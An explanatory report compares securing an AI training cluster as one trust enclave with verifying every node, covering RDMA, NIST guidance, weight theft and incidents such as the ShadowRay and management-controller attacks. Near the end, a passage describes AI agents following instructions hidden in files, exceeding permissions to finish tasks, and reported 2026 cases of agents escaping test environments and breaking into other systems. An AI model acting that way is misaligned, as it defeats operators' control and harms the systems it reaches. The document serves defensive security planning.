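# Treating an AI training cluster as one trust enclave, or verifying every node

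## How a training cluster works and where access checks can stand

An AI training cluster is a large group of servers that work together to train a single AI model. Each server, or node, usually contains several accelerators, a host processor that runs the operating system, and network cards. Accelerators are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic of training. A high-speed network called the fabric carries data between them. The largest clusters have more than 100,000 accelerators.

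An operator can protect such a machine and the model inside it in two broad ways. One is to treat the cluster as a single trust enclave, a group of machines that trust each other, with access checks only at the group's boundary. The other is per-node zero trust, which means authenticating, checking and authorising every node separately, wherever it is on the network. The choice depends a good deal on how the machines communicate, because an access check has to be on a path that data takes.

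### One step of a training job

A model consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. Large models have too many weights to fit in one chip's memory. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, calculates that 100 billion weights take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and that training often needs four to ten times as much memory as the weights alone. It also roughly estimates that a single GPU would need more than three years to train even a 1.3-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

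Training proceeds in steps. In the simplest arrangement, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and receives a different share of the training text. It runs the text through the model to produce predictions and measures how far they are from the real text. It then works backwards through the model to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. The gradients differ because each accelerator has processed different text, so the accelerators combine them and all apply the same update to their weights. The next step then starts from identical copies.

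The combining is a collective operation, a joint communication step in which all participating accelerators take part. The usual one here is all-reduce, which adds up the gradients across the group and leaves the total with every member. Each accelerator could simply send its whole gradient to every other, but a common method called ring all-reduce moves far less data. The accelerators form a logical ring and cut the gradient into as many chunks as there are accelerators. The chunks travel round the ring, and each accelerator adds its own values before passing a chunk on, until each holds the finished total for one chunk. The finished chunks then go round again so that every accelerator has all of them. With *p* accelerators and a gradient of *M* bytes, each accelerator sends

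2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* bytes

compared with (*p* − 1) × *M* for the simple method. For a small model of 128 million weights on eight GPUs, *M* is 256 megabytes, and each GPU sends about 450 megabytes per step instead of 1.8 gigabytes.

When a model is too large for one accelerator, engineers split it across several, which must also exchange intermediate results many times within a step. Avesani and colleagues consider eight GPUs that share the computation of each layer of the small model. Under their assumed timings, the GPUs perform an all-reduce on about 50 megabytes every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. A security check on each exchange would have to fit within that interval.

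All of this is synchronous. A collective operation ends only when every GPU in the group has joined it, so a GPU that arrives early must wait before starting its next task. *FlashMoE* (2025), a paper on faster communication between GPUs, aims to reduce this waiting. Because of the waiting, one slow node slows the whole job, and a failed node stops it. Training jobs therefore save periodic checkpoints, which contain the weights and whatever else the job needs to resume. After a failure, all the nodes restart from the last checkpoint.

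Failures often interrupt training in the largest clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta, where a normal step took about 20 seconds and a restart took up to 10 minutes. The paper puts the failure rate with 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, so the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. Meta's remedy was to divide the GPUs into replicas, groups of several thousand that each hold a copy of the model, and to take only the affected replica offline while the others continue. This raised useful time to 80%. A security check that cuts off a node during a run affects the job in the same way as a hardware fault.

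### The four zones of a cluster

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides common terms for the parts of such a system. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides supercomputers into four functional zones. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST opened for public comment in July 2026, applies the same division to AI data centres.

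| Zone | What stands there | What passes in and out |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, web portals, data transfer nodes; often a gateway for requests to finished models | Users and administrators log in; outside datasets enter; results leave |
| Management | Job scheduler, configuration and identity services, log storage, monitoring | Jobs, system images and settings go out to the nodes; logs and health readings come back |
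| Computing | The nodes and their accelerators, joined by the fabric | Training data comes in from storage; checkpoints go out; gradients circulate inside |
| Data storage | Parallel file systems, object storage, archives | Training data goes out to the nodes; checkpoints come in |

In the 2024 architecture, only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. An administrator logs in there, then passes further controls to reach the management zone. Guo and colleagues also recommend separate physical networks: a management network, one or more high-performance networks for the computing traffic, and others as needed, such as a network for users. An operator can therefore check access at several points before anyone reaches an individual node.

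A typical node connects to at least two of these networks. Its accelerators communicate over the fabric. Its baseboard management controller, a small service processor on the motherboard, connects to the management network and works independently of the operating system. An administrator can use the controller to restart the node, change how it boots and install new firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware). A check on the fabric alone would therefore miss access through the management network.

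On most shared file systems, according to Guo and colleagues, the operating system of the node that mounts the file system decides who may read which file. The check on access to a checkpoint may therefore run on the machine requesting it, and an attacker who controls a machine that can mount the file system controls all the data on it.

### The fabric and RDMA

The fabric has two levels. Within a node, and in newer designs within a whole rack, accelerators exchange data over very fast dedicated links such as Nvidia's NVLink. Between racks, data travels through switches over InfiniBand, a network technology built for supercomputers, or over Ethernet adapted for the same purpose. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the Meta cluster, which spans several buildings, the delay between GPUs in different racks in the same section of a building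 was 7 times as long as between two GPUs in the same rack. It was 15 times as long between sections and 30 times as long between buildings. Engineers therefore keep the most frequent exchanges on the fastest links and let less frequent ones, such as combining gradients across replicas, cross the longer distances.

An operator can also observe more between racks than inside them. Avesani and colleagues point out that standard tools can often capture and analyse traffic on the Ethernet variant, whereas links such as NVLink are proprietary and hard to inspect without special hardware. A monitoring or filtering device is therefore conceivable between racks, but inside a rack an operator depends largely on what the manufacturer has built in.

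Clusters rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA) to move data between nodes, and this probably affects where checks can stand more than any other technical fact. In an ordinary network transfer, the application calls the kernel (the core of the operating system), which copies the data into its own buffer, divides it into packets and passes them to the network card. The receiving machine does the same in reverse. With RDMA, as *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III* (2026) explains, the application only places a request in a queue on the network card. The card reads the data directly from memory that the application has registered and sends it to the remote card, which writes it directly into the remote application's registered memory. The remote processor takes no part, and in a one-sided write the remote application is not notified when data arrives. An extension called GPUDirect RDMA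 lets the network card read and write the accelerator's own memory.

Bypassing the operating system saves time and processor capacity, but most security software runs in the operating system or on top of it. Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) conclude in *RoCE BALBOA* that a transfer that bypasses the operating system also bypasses every access control and security feature in it. Guo and colleagues give the example of SELinux, a module that restricts what programs on a Linux machine may do. TLS, the usual encryption for network connections, cannot be used either, because it needs software on the path. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes the main substitute, encryption in the network card itself. Google's PSP protocol is one example.

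RDMA has some built-in checks. A request has to carry a key for the memory region it addresses, and the receiving card compares packet numbers with the sequence it expects. Heer and colleagues consider these checks insufficient, citing earlier work in which researchers hijacked existing RDMA connections with little difficulty. Access checks on this traffic therefore need a different location than in an office network. They can go in the network card or the switch, or run when two nodes first open a connection. Checking at connection time has the advantage of delaying only the start of a job, not each exchange, but startup is already slow. Salpekar and colleagues found that opening all the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

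### What is worth stealing or corrupting

The model's weights are the most valuable item in the cluster. RAND, a US research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Someone who copies them gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it. While a job runs, each node holds all or part of the weights in its accelerators' memory.

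They also sit in storage, as checkpoints. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, points out that a checkpoint is both the means of recovering from a failure and a portable copy of the model. An operator needs checkpoints at the failure rates described above, so the cluster regularly produces a file that a thief would want.

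*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, covers more than model weights. Its list of assets includes research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, as well as inputs and outputs. Inputs matter because an attacker could plant poisoned training data, and outputs matter because a rival could use them to imitate the model. The draft also asks the operator to keep these assets intact and available, as well as secret. An intruder might prefer to damage or delay a model rather than copy it.

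Even accidental damage can be hard to find. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and some of the searches took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. A saboteur would presumably choose a less conspicuous change.

### Zero trust and the position of the last check

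The terms for describing access checks come from another NIST publication, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request for access, with the fewest privileges the task requires, on "a network viewed as compromised". A machine is not trusted just because it is on the internal network.

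Two components handle each access request. The policy decision point determines whether to allow it. Within the decision point, a policy engine checks the request against the organisation's rules and the available information about the requester, and a policy administrator passes on the result. The policy enforcement point opens allowed connections, monitors them and ends them when necessary. For example, when an engineer asks to read a checkpoint, a gateway in front of the storage system acts as the enforcement point and forwards the request to the decision point. The decision point checks the engineer's identity, the state of the engineer's computer and what the rules permit, and the gateway then opens or refuses the connection.

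Rose and colleagues call the area beyond the enforcement point the implicit trust zone. Everything in it has the same level of trust because it has passed the same check. They compare it to an airport, where passengers who have passed through security share the boarding area with staff and aircrew, and the airport treats all of them as trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who are already past it. Rose and colleagues therefore want the zone to be as small as possible, with enforcement points close to the resources they protect, though they also describe a deployment in which one gateway serves a group of resources.

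If a training cluster were secured like an airport, the checkpoint would be in the access zone, and the boarding area would be the computing zone with its thousands of nodes. Moving the check further in is harder than in an office network because most traffic flows between the nodes and never crosses the boundary, and FAI found that accelerator fabrics lack the inspection and enforcement points that existing security standards rely on.

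The last enforcement point can be at the cluster's edge or at each node. If it is at the edge, the whole computing zone is one implicit trust zone, and an attacker who controls one node meets no further access check on the way to the others. If it is at each node, the trust zone shrinks to a single server, but the checks have to work on traffic that bypasses the operating system, and a delay at one node can slow the whole job because every node waits for the slowest.

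## The two positions, stated exactly

Whether to put the last check at the cluster's edge or at each node depends on several separate claims about attackers, costs and the training job. Each position's argument combines some of these claims.

### The enclave argument

1. A training job is one subject with one owner. Every node runs the same program for the same organisation.
2. Access checks between the nodes cost more in training speed and staff time than they return in security.
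3. The boundary is narrow enough for the operator to control everything that crosses it.
4. Therefore the operator should check access at the boundary and let the machines inside trust each other.

The claim about ownership implies that there would rarely be a reason for internal checks to refuse a request. This is persuasive for traffic on the fabric, because an all-reduce needs every node in the group and refusing a connection between two of them would stop the training. It is less persuasive elsewhere. A node has to exchange gradients with its partners and save its part of each checkpoint, but it doesn't need to read last month's checkpoints, reconfigure a switch or install firmware on a neighbouring node, so even a single owner can have good reasons to deny it that access.

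The claim about the boundary can mean that having few ways in may keep attackers out altogether, or that having few ways out may stop an attacker already inside from removing the weights. A supporter who relies on the second meaning can accept that break-ins happen. But limiting the ways out gives no protection against sabotage, because a saboteur does not need to take anything out.

### The per-node argument

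1. Sooner or later an attacker will control at least one machine inside the boundary.
2. If the machines inside trust each other because of where they are, the attacker can move from that machine to the others. Security engineers call this lateral movement.
3. Checks at each node would stop the movement, or slow it enough for the operator to respond.
4. The operator can bear the cost of those checks.
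5. Therefore no machine should receive access because of its place on the network.

The opening premise, usually called "assume breach", is as much a design rule as a forecast. An operator may think a break-in is unlikely in any given year and still design for one because the weights are valuable.

How much the spread matters depends on what the first compromised machine holds. If it has a full copy of the weights in memory, a thief gains little by reaching the others and only has to get the copy out. If the model is split across hundreds of accelerators, the thief has to reach many nodes or find a checkpoint, which a single node with access to the checkpoint store could provide. The premise about spread therefore matters more for the largest models.

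The two arguments directly contradict each other only on cost. An operator can believe, without contradiction, both that the boundary has few crossings and that somebody will eventually get through one. Most of the practical disagreement is about how much spending the remaining risk justifies.

### What the zero trust guidance supports

Supporters of per-node checks can cite most of NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" (Rose et al.). Its seven tenets would apply to a training cluster roughly as follows.

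| Tenet | In a training cluster |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and computing service as a resource | Each node and storage server needs protection of its own |
| Secure all communication, whatever its network location | Gradients on the fabric need protection just as internet traffic does |
| Grant access per session, with the least privilege the task needs | A node's right to save a checkpoint gives it no right to read older ones |
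| Decide by a dynamic policy that considers the user, the application and the machine | A node with outdated firmware can lose access |
| Monitor the integrity of every machine | The operator measures firmware and software on all nodes |
| Enforce authentication and authorisation before access, and keep re-evaluating | A job that runs for weeks comes up for review while it runs |
| Collect as much information as possible and use it to improve security | Records from nodes and networks help the operator revise the access rules |

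Rose and colleagues say that treating the network as compromised means "authenticating all connections and encrypting all traffic". Read literally, that covers every link between accelerators.

Yet the same publication includes an enclave among its four ways of deploying zero trust:

- With an agent and a gateway, software on the user's machine requests access, and a gateway directly in front of each resource admits only approved connections.
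- In an enclave-based deployment, the gateway stands at the boundary of a group of resources, such as a data centre.
- With a portal, one gateway receives all requests and the user's machine needs no special software. The organisation then knows less about that machine.
- With sandboxing, approved applications run in isolated compartments, which may protect them if the rest of the machine is compromised.

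The enclave model suits resources that serve a single business function, or that cannot work with a gateway of their own, such as an old database. A training cluster has a single function, and it comes close to meeting the second condition because RDMA traffic bypasses the software in which a gateway would normally run. The drawback, according to Rose and colleagues, is that the gateway protects a collection and may be unable to protect each resource individually, which is the per-node side's objection. Users may also see resources that they have no right to use.

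Both sides can therefore cite the document, but it favours per-node verification. Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal and accept that an organisation may not implement all of them in their purest form. They want implicit trust zones to shrink while systems stay available and authentication causes little delay. An operator who leaves thousands of nodes in one zone can appeal to that qualification, but must show evidence that a smaller zone would do real harm to training.

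An enclave supporter might reply that zero trust addresses a different problem. It arose as organisations adopted remote work, employees' own devices and cloud services, and it explicitly assumes that some devices on the network may not belong to the organisation. A laboratory that owns every machine in its cluster has no such devices. This objection has some force, but Rose and colleagues also give a reason for zero trust that applies regardless of who owns the machines, which is that nothing hinders attackers' movement once they are past the perimeter.

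### What the supercomputer guidance supports

NIST's guidance for supercomputers is closer to the enclave position. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to suit these machines, including those that train AI models. It starts from the "moderate" baseline, the middle of NIST's three levels, adds one control for a total of 288, and gives special guidance or discussion for 60 of them. The 2025 text was a public draft, and operators should take the binding wording of each control from the final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), which has the same baseline and the same number of tailored controls.

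In the draft, the four zones of a supercomputer count as "one unified system component". A user's job may open connections between authorised processes on different nodes. These count as authorised internal connections if they stay within the computing zone. This is nearly the enclave supporter's claim that a job is one subject.

Guo and colleagues write in the draft that encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time". They suggest instead using private, non-routable networks, whose addresses cannot be reached from outside. Their example is traffic between processes that use the Message Passing Interface, a standard way for the parts of a supercomputer program to exchange data. A private network keeps outsiders away from the traffic, but unlike encryption, it does not protect against an attacker who already controls a machine on that network. The draft anticipates that internal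 encryption may become feasible as hardware and software improve.

Requiring users to re-authenticate, or prove their identity again during a session, can interrupt a job that has been running for days. Operators of supercomputers therefore often set the time before re-authentication to infinity, and the draft advises against automatically ending sessions with running jobs. Users need multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) to enter the system, but may then connect from node to node without it, provided they keep the same identity.

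These concessions apply mainly to jobs and their users. The draft keeps normal re-authentication for administrators in the management zone and requires it for storage administrators. Only administrators may enter the management zone, and they must use an approved path that ordinary users do not share. Users may reach only the computing nodes the job scheduler has assigned them, and rights in one zone must not automatically carry over to another. An operator who followed this guidance would have one large trust zone for each running job, with several checks around it, so the overlay does not support letting every machine in the building trust every other.

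The draft is more permissive about stored data. Users cannot log in to the storage servers, but they can read and write files through the file system on the nodes, and Guo and colleagues advise against any additional authorisation once a user has entered the supercomputer. This is convenient for a scientist who opens thousands of files, but at an AI developer, someone who stole a session could access any checkpoints the file permissions allow without further approval from the operator.

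The overlay's moderate baseline also limits how far it can support the enclave side. The baseline suits a wide range of supercomputers, and Guo and colleagues let operators add to it. An AI developer that expects attacks by a capable state would have to add to it. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft standard addresses that threat, intend to build on much stricter US government baselines.

NIST has not settled the question for AI. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which builds on the overlay, recommends zero trust for AI data centres. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk by Lowell Wofford of Amazon Web Services, "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?", for a workshop in the same month.

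### A hardened enclave and a flat network

Critics of perimeter security usually have in mind an older design, the flat network, where a firewall separates an organisation from the internet and almost any machine behind it can contact almost any other. Employees read email and browse the web on the same network that holds the valuable data. The boundary has many openings, and a logged-in user can reach many resources.

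Members of a hardened enclave also trust each other, but almost everything else about it is different. Thiergart and colleagues give the most demanding example. Their network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any external network. Inside it they place "Weight Enclaves", which hold only the systems that need direct access to the protected weights. These systems run only software that the operator has tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers cannot write and run code interactively there, and experiments take place elsewhere on the air-gapped network. A physical limit restricts outgoing bandwidth, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

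NIST's general control on boundary protection, as CSF Tools' *SC* reproduces it, also requires an organisation to monitor and control communications at its external interfaces and at "key internal managed interfaces". The overlay draft leaves this control unchanged. A cluster with a firewall at its edge but no control between its management and computing zones would probably fail to meet it.

An intruder on an office network can usually download tools, run them and send files out through an ordinary web connection. A hardened enclave obstructs each of these steps, so the frequency of lateral movement in past office break-ins is only indirect evidence about training clusters. The per-node argument still applies. Hardening makes an initial break-in less likely and its results harder to use, but hardening alone adds no checks between nodes, so an attacker who managed to run code on one node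 could still exploit the trust of the others.

Thiergart and colleagues evidently think this residual risk is too large for the threat they address. They require accelerators inside the Weight Enclave to authenticate each other without relying on the host processor before exchanging data. They therefore reject the conclusion of the pure enclave argument, although their design, the strictest of the enclave designs, relies heavily on a controlled boundary.

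### Five meanings of "per-node"

The demand to verify every node is also ambiguous. It can refer to at least five measures, and an operator may adopt some without the others.

| Measure | What it establishes | When it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Node identity | Which machine this is | On enrolment in the cluster |
| Authenticated peers | That the machine at the other end of a connection is the expected one | When two nodes connect |
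| Encrypted links | That nobody along the path can read the data | On every packet |
| Attested state | Which firmware and software a machine is running | At start-up, and later if the operator wishes |
| Authorisation of each request | That this user, program and machine may use this resource now | At each session or each request |

Some systems identify a machine by its network address, which is weak evidence of identity because another machine can imitate it. Rose and colleagues therefore want organisations to rely on credentials they issue themselves. Even strong credentials do little if nodes never check each other's, because a cluster with a perfect register of its machines may still let any of them connect to any other.

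Authentication at the start of a connection does not protect the data that follows. Unless each packet is encrypted or otherwise protected, an attacker on the path may read the traffic or insert packets. Encryption does not show that the machines at either end can be trusted, because a node that an attacker controls will still encrypt its traffic correctly.

Attestation can reveal that a node is running altered firmware, provided the measurement covers the altered part. But a node in perfect condition may still be carrying out instructions from someone with a stolen password. Whether that person may read a particular checkpoint is an authorisation decision, and the condition of the hardware is only one factor in it.

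Official texts differ on which of these measures they call for. Rose and colleagues want all connections authenticated, all traffic encrypted, the condition of every machine monitored and access granted per session, but they do not require hardware-signed attestation. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to have identities anchored in hardware, attest their state and encrypt the links between them. Guo and colleagues relax internal encryption in the overlay draft but leave the control on device authentication unchanged. Under NIST's discussion of that control, however, an organisation may apply it to a limited number or type of devices, because authentication is difficult on a large scale. An operator could therefore comply by authenticating every node or only a few gateways.

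The word "request" is also ambiguous. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of per-request decisions, but one of their tenets grants access per session, and they allow that the evaluation may have happened "sometime recently". If a session is a whole training job, the operator needs one decision for each node at the start and some monitoring afterwards. If every collective operation is a request, the nodes may need a decision every few milliseconds. The claim that internal checks add too much overhead is far more plausible in the second case, so anyone who makes it should specify which check they mean.

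### Three test cases

The case for an enclave is strongest when a single company owns all the machines and runs a single job on them. Even then, whether the job is one subject depends on how "subject" is defined. Rose and colleagues define it as a combination of user, application and device. By that definition, a job on 10,000 nodes has one user and one application but 10,000 devices, so it counts as 10,000 subjects. The job is one subject only if the whole cluster counts as one device, which is roughly how the overlay draft treats it.

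Treating the job as one subject makes sense as long as the nodes are interchangeable. It stops making sense once one of them runs an attacker's code, because the machines then no longer act for the same party. Calling the job one subject therefore partly assumes that no node has been compromised, which the per-node side disputes. The enclave supporter does better to argue from cost and from the boundary, and to use common ownership only to show that the access rules can be simple.

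The premise of a single subject fails when many teams share a cluster. Two teams at the same company may have no reason to read each other's models, and a cloud provider's customers may be competitors. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a supercomputer with several tenants may need its own overlay. Even for ordinary shared machines, their draft requires operators to clear a user's data from an accelerator before assigning it to the next user. They also accept that a list of permitted software may be impractical where users write their own programs, so a shared research cluster cannot easily adopt a Weight Enclave's signed-code rule.

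The enclave position can still work if the operator draws a separate enclave around each job. The nodes that the scheduler assigns to a job trust each other and treat the rest of the cluster as outside. But the boundary now runs through the fabric and moves whenever a job starts or ends, so the switches, the network cards or the nodes have to recognise which machine belongs to which job and block the rest. This requires at least node identity and some authorisation of connections, although traffic within a job can remain unchecked. Rose and colleagues call a related approach micro-segmentation, in which a gateway, or software on the machines themselves, guards a single resource or a small group of related ones.

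Guo and Tomlinson note that two tenants may share one accelerator. In that case, even a single node is too large to treat as one unit of trust, because authenticating the machine doesn't identify which tenant's program sent a request. The operator has to separate the programs inside it.

A company may split one training run across several sites because it lacks the electricity or space to put all its accelerators in one place. All the nodes may still serve one owner and one job, but the claim that the enclave has a narrow boundary is harder to defend, because the links between sites carry training traffic through places the company does not fully control.

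As a rough calculation, suppose that two sites each hold a copy of a model with 100 billion weights and combine their gradients at every step, at two bytes per weight. With ring all-reduce, each site sends 200 gigabytes per step, as much data as the weights themselves. At the 20-second steps that Salpekar and colleagues describe, that is 10 gigabytes per second. An outbound limit low enough to make stealing the weights take days would also make this kind of training impossible.

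Thiergart and colleagues resolve the conflict in favour of security. Each Weight Enclave has to stay within one facility, and transfers above its bandwidth limit go by encrypted physical media. They concede that this may rule out training across distant sites or require very different methods, and give the speculative example of exchanging gradients once a day. They also leave open whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a capable state, even with several encryption devices in series.

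An operator who connects the sites must decide whether to treat them as one enclave or two. With one, every node at the more secure site trusts an intruder at the other. With two, each site checks what arrives from its partner, but the partner's gradients still have to enter the model. Authentication can show that the gradients came from the right machines, and encryption can keep them private in transit, but neither can show that the sender computed them correctly. A bad gradient from one site changes the weights at both.

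## How attackers get in, and what one compromised node can reach

The case for verifying every node is based on the premise that an attacker will eventually control a machine inside the boundary. Published incidents give some evidence for this, but most involve university supercomputers, company servers or smaller AI clusters. The damage depends on what the first compromised machine holds and can contact, which varies greatly with how engineers divide up the training job.

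### Stolen logins at supercomputing centres

In May 2020, supercomputing centres across Europe discovered intruders on their machines. The UK's national service ARCHER, the Leibniz and Jülich centres in Germany and the Swiss national centre were among those that closed off access (WeLiveSecurity, 2020). The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, analysed two of the incidents. It found that the attacker had logged in with stolen credentials for SSH, the standard program for working on a remote machine, and mined cryptocurrency on the computers. The team described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). EGI (2020) had no evidence that the intruders had reached the federation's own data centres.

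*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes the attack on the University of Bath, where Davenport led the response. A warning about ARCHER reached Bath late on 11 May. Two days later the team concluded that an intruder had compromised Bath's own supercomputer, and took it offline until 22 May. Bath dated the start of the attack to about 3 May, so the intruder had roughly ten days before the team detected the attack. Another centre found that the intruder had gained root privileges, which give full control of the operating system. Davenport writes that the unclassified security community still does not know how the intruder gained them.

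The attack spread easily because researchers often have accounts at several centres. SSH keeps a list of the machines a user has connected to, and often a file of instructions for reaching others, so an intruder who takes over an account can see which machines to try next. Many users log in with a private key stored in a file, and the administrator of the receiving machine cannot tell whether they have protected it with a passphrase. Davenport thinks SSH suited an environment where the hostile parties were outside, but does not suit this one. He also suspects that the mining may have been camouflage for the attack's real purpose.

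These intrusions are only an analogy for an attack on a frontier training cluster. Bath's machine had 400 users, half of them students, and an AI developer can admit far fewer people and require stronger proof of identity. But the boundary was designed to let in anyone with valid credentials, and it did. The episode is better evidence of how intruders move between machines that trust each other than of how often they would get into a hardened cluster.

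### Exposed Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that distributes AI work across many machines. Its developers built it for a trusted network, so anyone who can reach its job interface can run code on the cluster without a password. The documentation tells users to enforce security outside the Ray cluster, which means Ray relies almost entirely on the trust enclave around it.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe two waves of attacks on clusters whose operators had left this interface open to the internet. Both work for Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks. In March 2024 the company reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers, mining cryptocurrency on them and stealing data from running AI jobs. In November 2025 it found a second campaign by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. They proceeded roughly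 as follows:

1. They sent a tiny job to many internet addresses. The job made any machine that ran it contact the attackers, which identified the open clusters.
2. They submitted a larger job to a cluster that had responded.
3. That job asked Ray for a list of all live nodes, then scheduled a copy of the malicious program on each.
4. The program mined cryptocurrency with about 60% of the processors, and hid its use of the GPUs from Ray's monitoring display.

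The third step needed no further break-in because the nodes accepted the work from their own scheduler. A check that only identified the machine that sent the job would have let it through. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but that number includes decoys set up by security researchers, and only some of the servers were vulnerable or compromised.

An enclave supporter can fairly reply that these operators had no enclave, since they had ignored the instruction to put a boundary around Ray. But keeping Ray off the internet would presumably not have been enough against a second flaw. Older versions of Ray had too little protection against attacks through a web browser, as Paganini (2026) explains in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, and an engineer's browser may well be on the trusted side of the boundary.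 Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed in August 2026 that attackers were exploiting this flaw.

The exposed servers belonged to start-ups, research laboratories and users of cloud services, and the attackers looked particularly for clusters of Nvidia's A100 accelerators. This case is closer to frontier training than the university supercomputers are. But the attackers were searching the whole internet for easy targets, and a state that wanted one particular model would attack differently.

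### Flaws in management controllers

The baseboard management controller on each node attracts attackers because it controls booting and firmware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how a research team at the company examined the controller firmware that American Megatrends supplies to much of the industry. The team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. After taking over the controller, the researchers used its remote keyboard and screen to change the boot settings and get a command line on the host without a user's password. They also confirmed that the controller could disable Secure Boot, the feature that stops a machine from starting unapproved software.

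Attackers have also used such flaws. In June 2025 CISA added a different vulnerability in American Megatrends firmware, described in NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, to its catalogue of flaws under active exploitation. Eclypsium, which discovered the vulnerability, says in *A Historic First* that it was the first controller flaw in the catalogue. Greenbone lists the server models on which the exploit is known to work, including the HPE Cray XD670, which is from a supercomputer line.

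The most extensive measurements come from *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Moore, who runs a company that sells network discovery software, scanned 130,448 management devices on internal company networks, nearly all of them baseboard controllers. An attacker on the same network could take over 8.3% of them without a credential by using already known flaws, or 29.2% by also using flaws Moore's team had just found. These were ordinary company servers, and a frontier developer may maintain its machines better. But runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists affected controllers from Dell, HPE and Supermicro, as well as OpenBMC, the open-source software that Moore also finds in the servers of the largest cloud companies.

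Moore's team found these flaws by running several AI models over 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers. The team used 38 billion tokens in a month and confirmed 123 findings. Attackers have access to similar tools. Guo and Tomlinson expect AI to make it cheaper to develop attacks on previously unknown flaws, and they report that the time between a flaw's publication and its first use has fallen sharply since 2018.

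### Insiders, suppliers and AI agents

Some attackers are insiders who already have access. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*, 2026). He had taken thousands of pages of confidential information while secretly working for two Chinese companies. Prosecutors said the files showed how Google designs, builds and operates the data centres that train its large models (Tseng, 2026). In September a judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

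Ding's case concerns a frontier developer's training infrastructure, but he took documents about the clusters and, as far as these reports show, did not attack a running one. An allegation from October 2026 also does not involve an attack on a running cluster. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that US prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met. Both cases show that someone with legitimate access may be willing to abuse it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists phishing, extortion and espionage against people among the most common ways into an AI company.

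An attacker can also get in through software or hardware that the operator installs. In December 2022 a malicious software package called torchtriton reached users of PyTorch, a framework widely used to train models. Guo and Tomlinson cite this case and a criminal group that planted harmful code in public AI software repositories in 2024. They are equally concerned that an attacker may install a back door in hardware before the buyer receives it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China. That dependency creates an opportunity for an attack but is not evidence that one has taken place. When an operator installs a corrupted package on its nodes, the package passes the boundary as approved software and usually reaches all of them at once.

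AI agents are a newer kind of insider. Guo and Tomlinson count them as insiders because they act autonomously with access the organisation has given them. An agent that writes training code or restarts failed jobs may hold credentials for the scheduler and the checkpoint store. It could do harm if an attacker hides instructions in a file it reads, or if it exceeds its permissions to finish a task. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. An operator that uses agents to run its cluster can no longer rely on the boundary to separate trusted staff from possible attackers.

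None of the cases above is an intrusion into a frontier developer's training cluster. The Google case comes closest in its target, and the Ray attacks come closest in their technique. The public record is probably incomplete, since victims have little reason to publish. FAI says the industry also lacks a common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights, tampering with checkpoints or sabotage of a training run, which makes them harder to report consistently. Nevo judges that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and protect them from the most capable states. Although this is an expert's opinion and doesn't measure how often break-ins happen, it makes "assume breach" a sensible design rule for a developer that expects attacks from such states.

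### How much of the model one node holds

Whether an attacker who controls one node can steal the model depends on how the engineers have divided it. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Avesani and colleagues estimate that training it would need 8 to 20 terabytes of memory, so the engineers have to spread the job over many nodes, which they can do in several ways.

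One approach is to have each node store a small share of the weights. Just before the computation reaches a layer, every node gathers that layer's weights from the others, uses them and discards them. With 1,000 nodes and 2 terabytes of weights, each node permanently stores only 2 gigabytes, but all 2 terabytes pass through it during each step.

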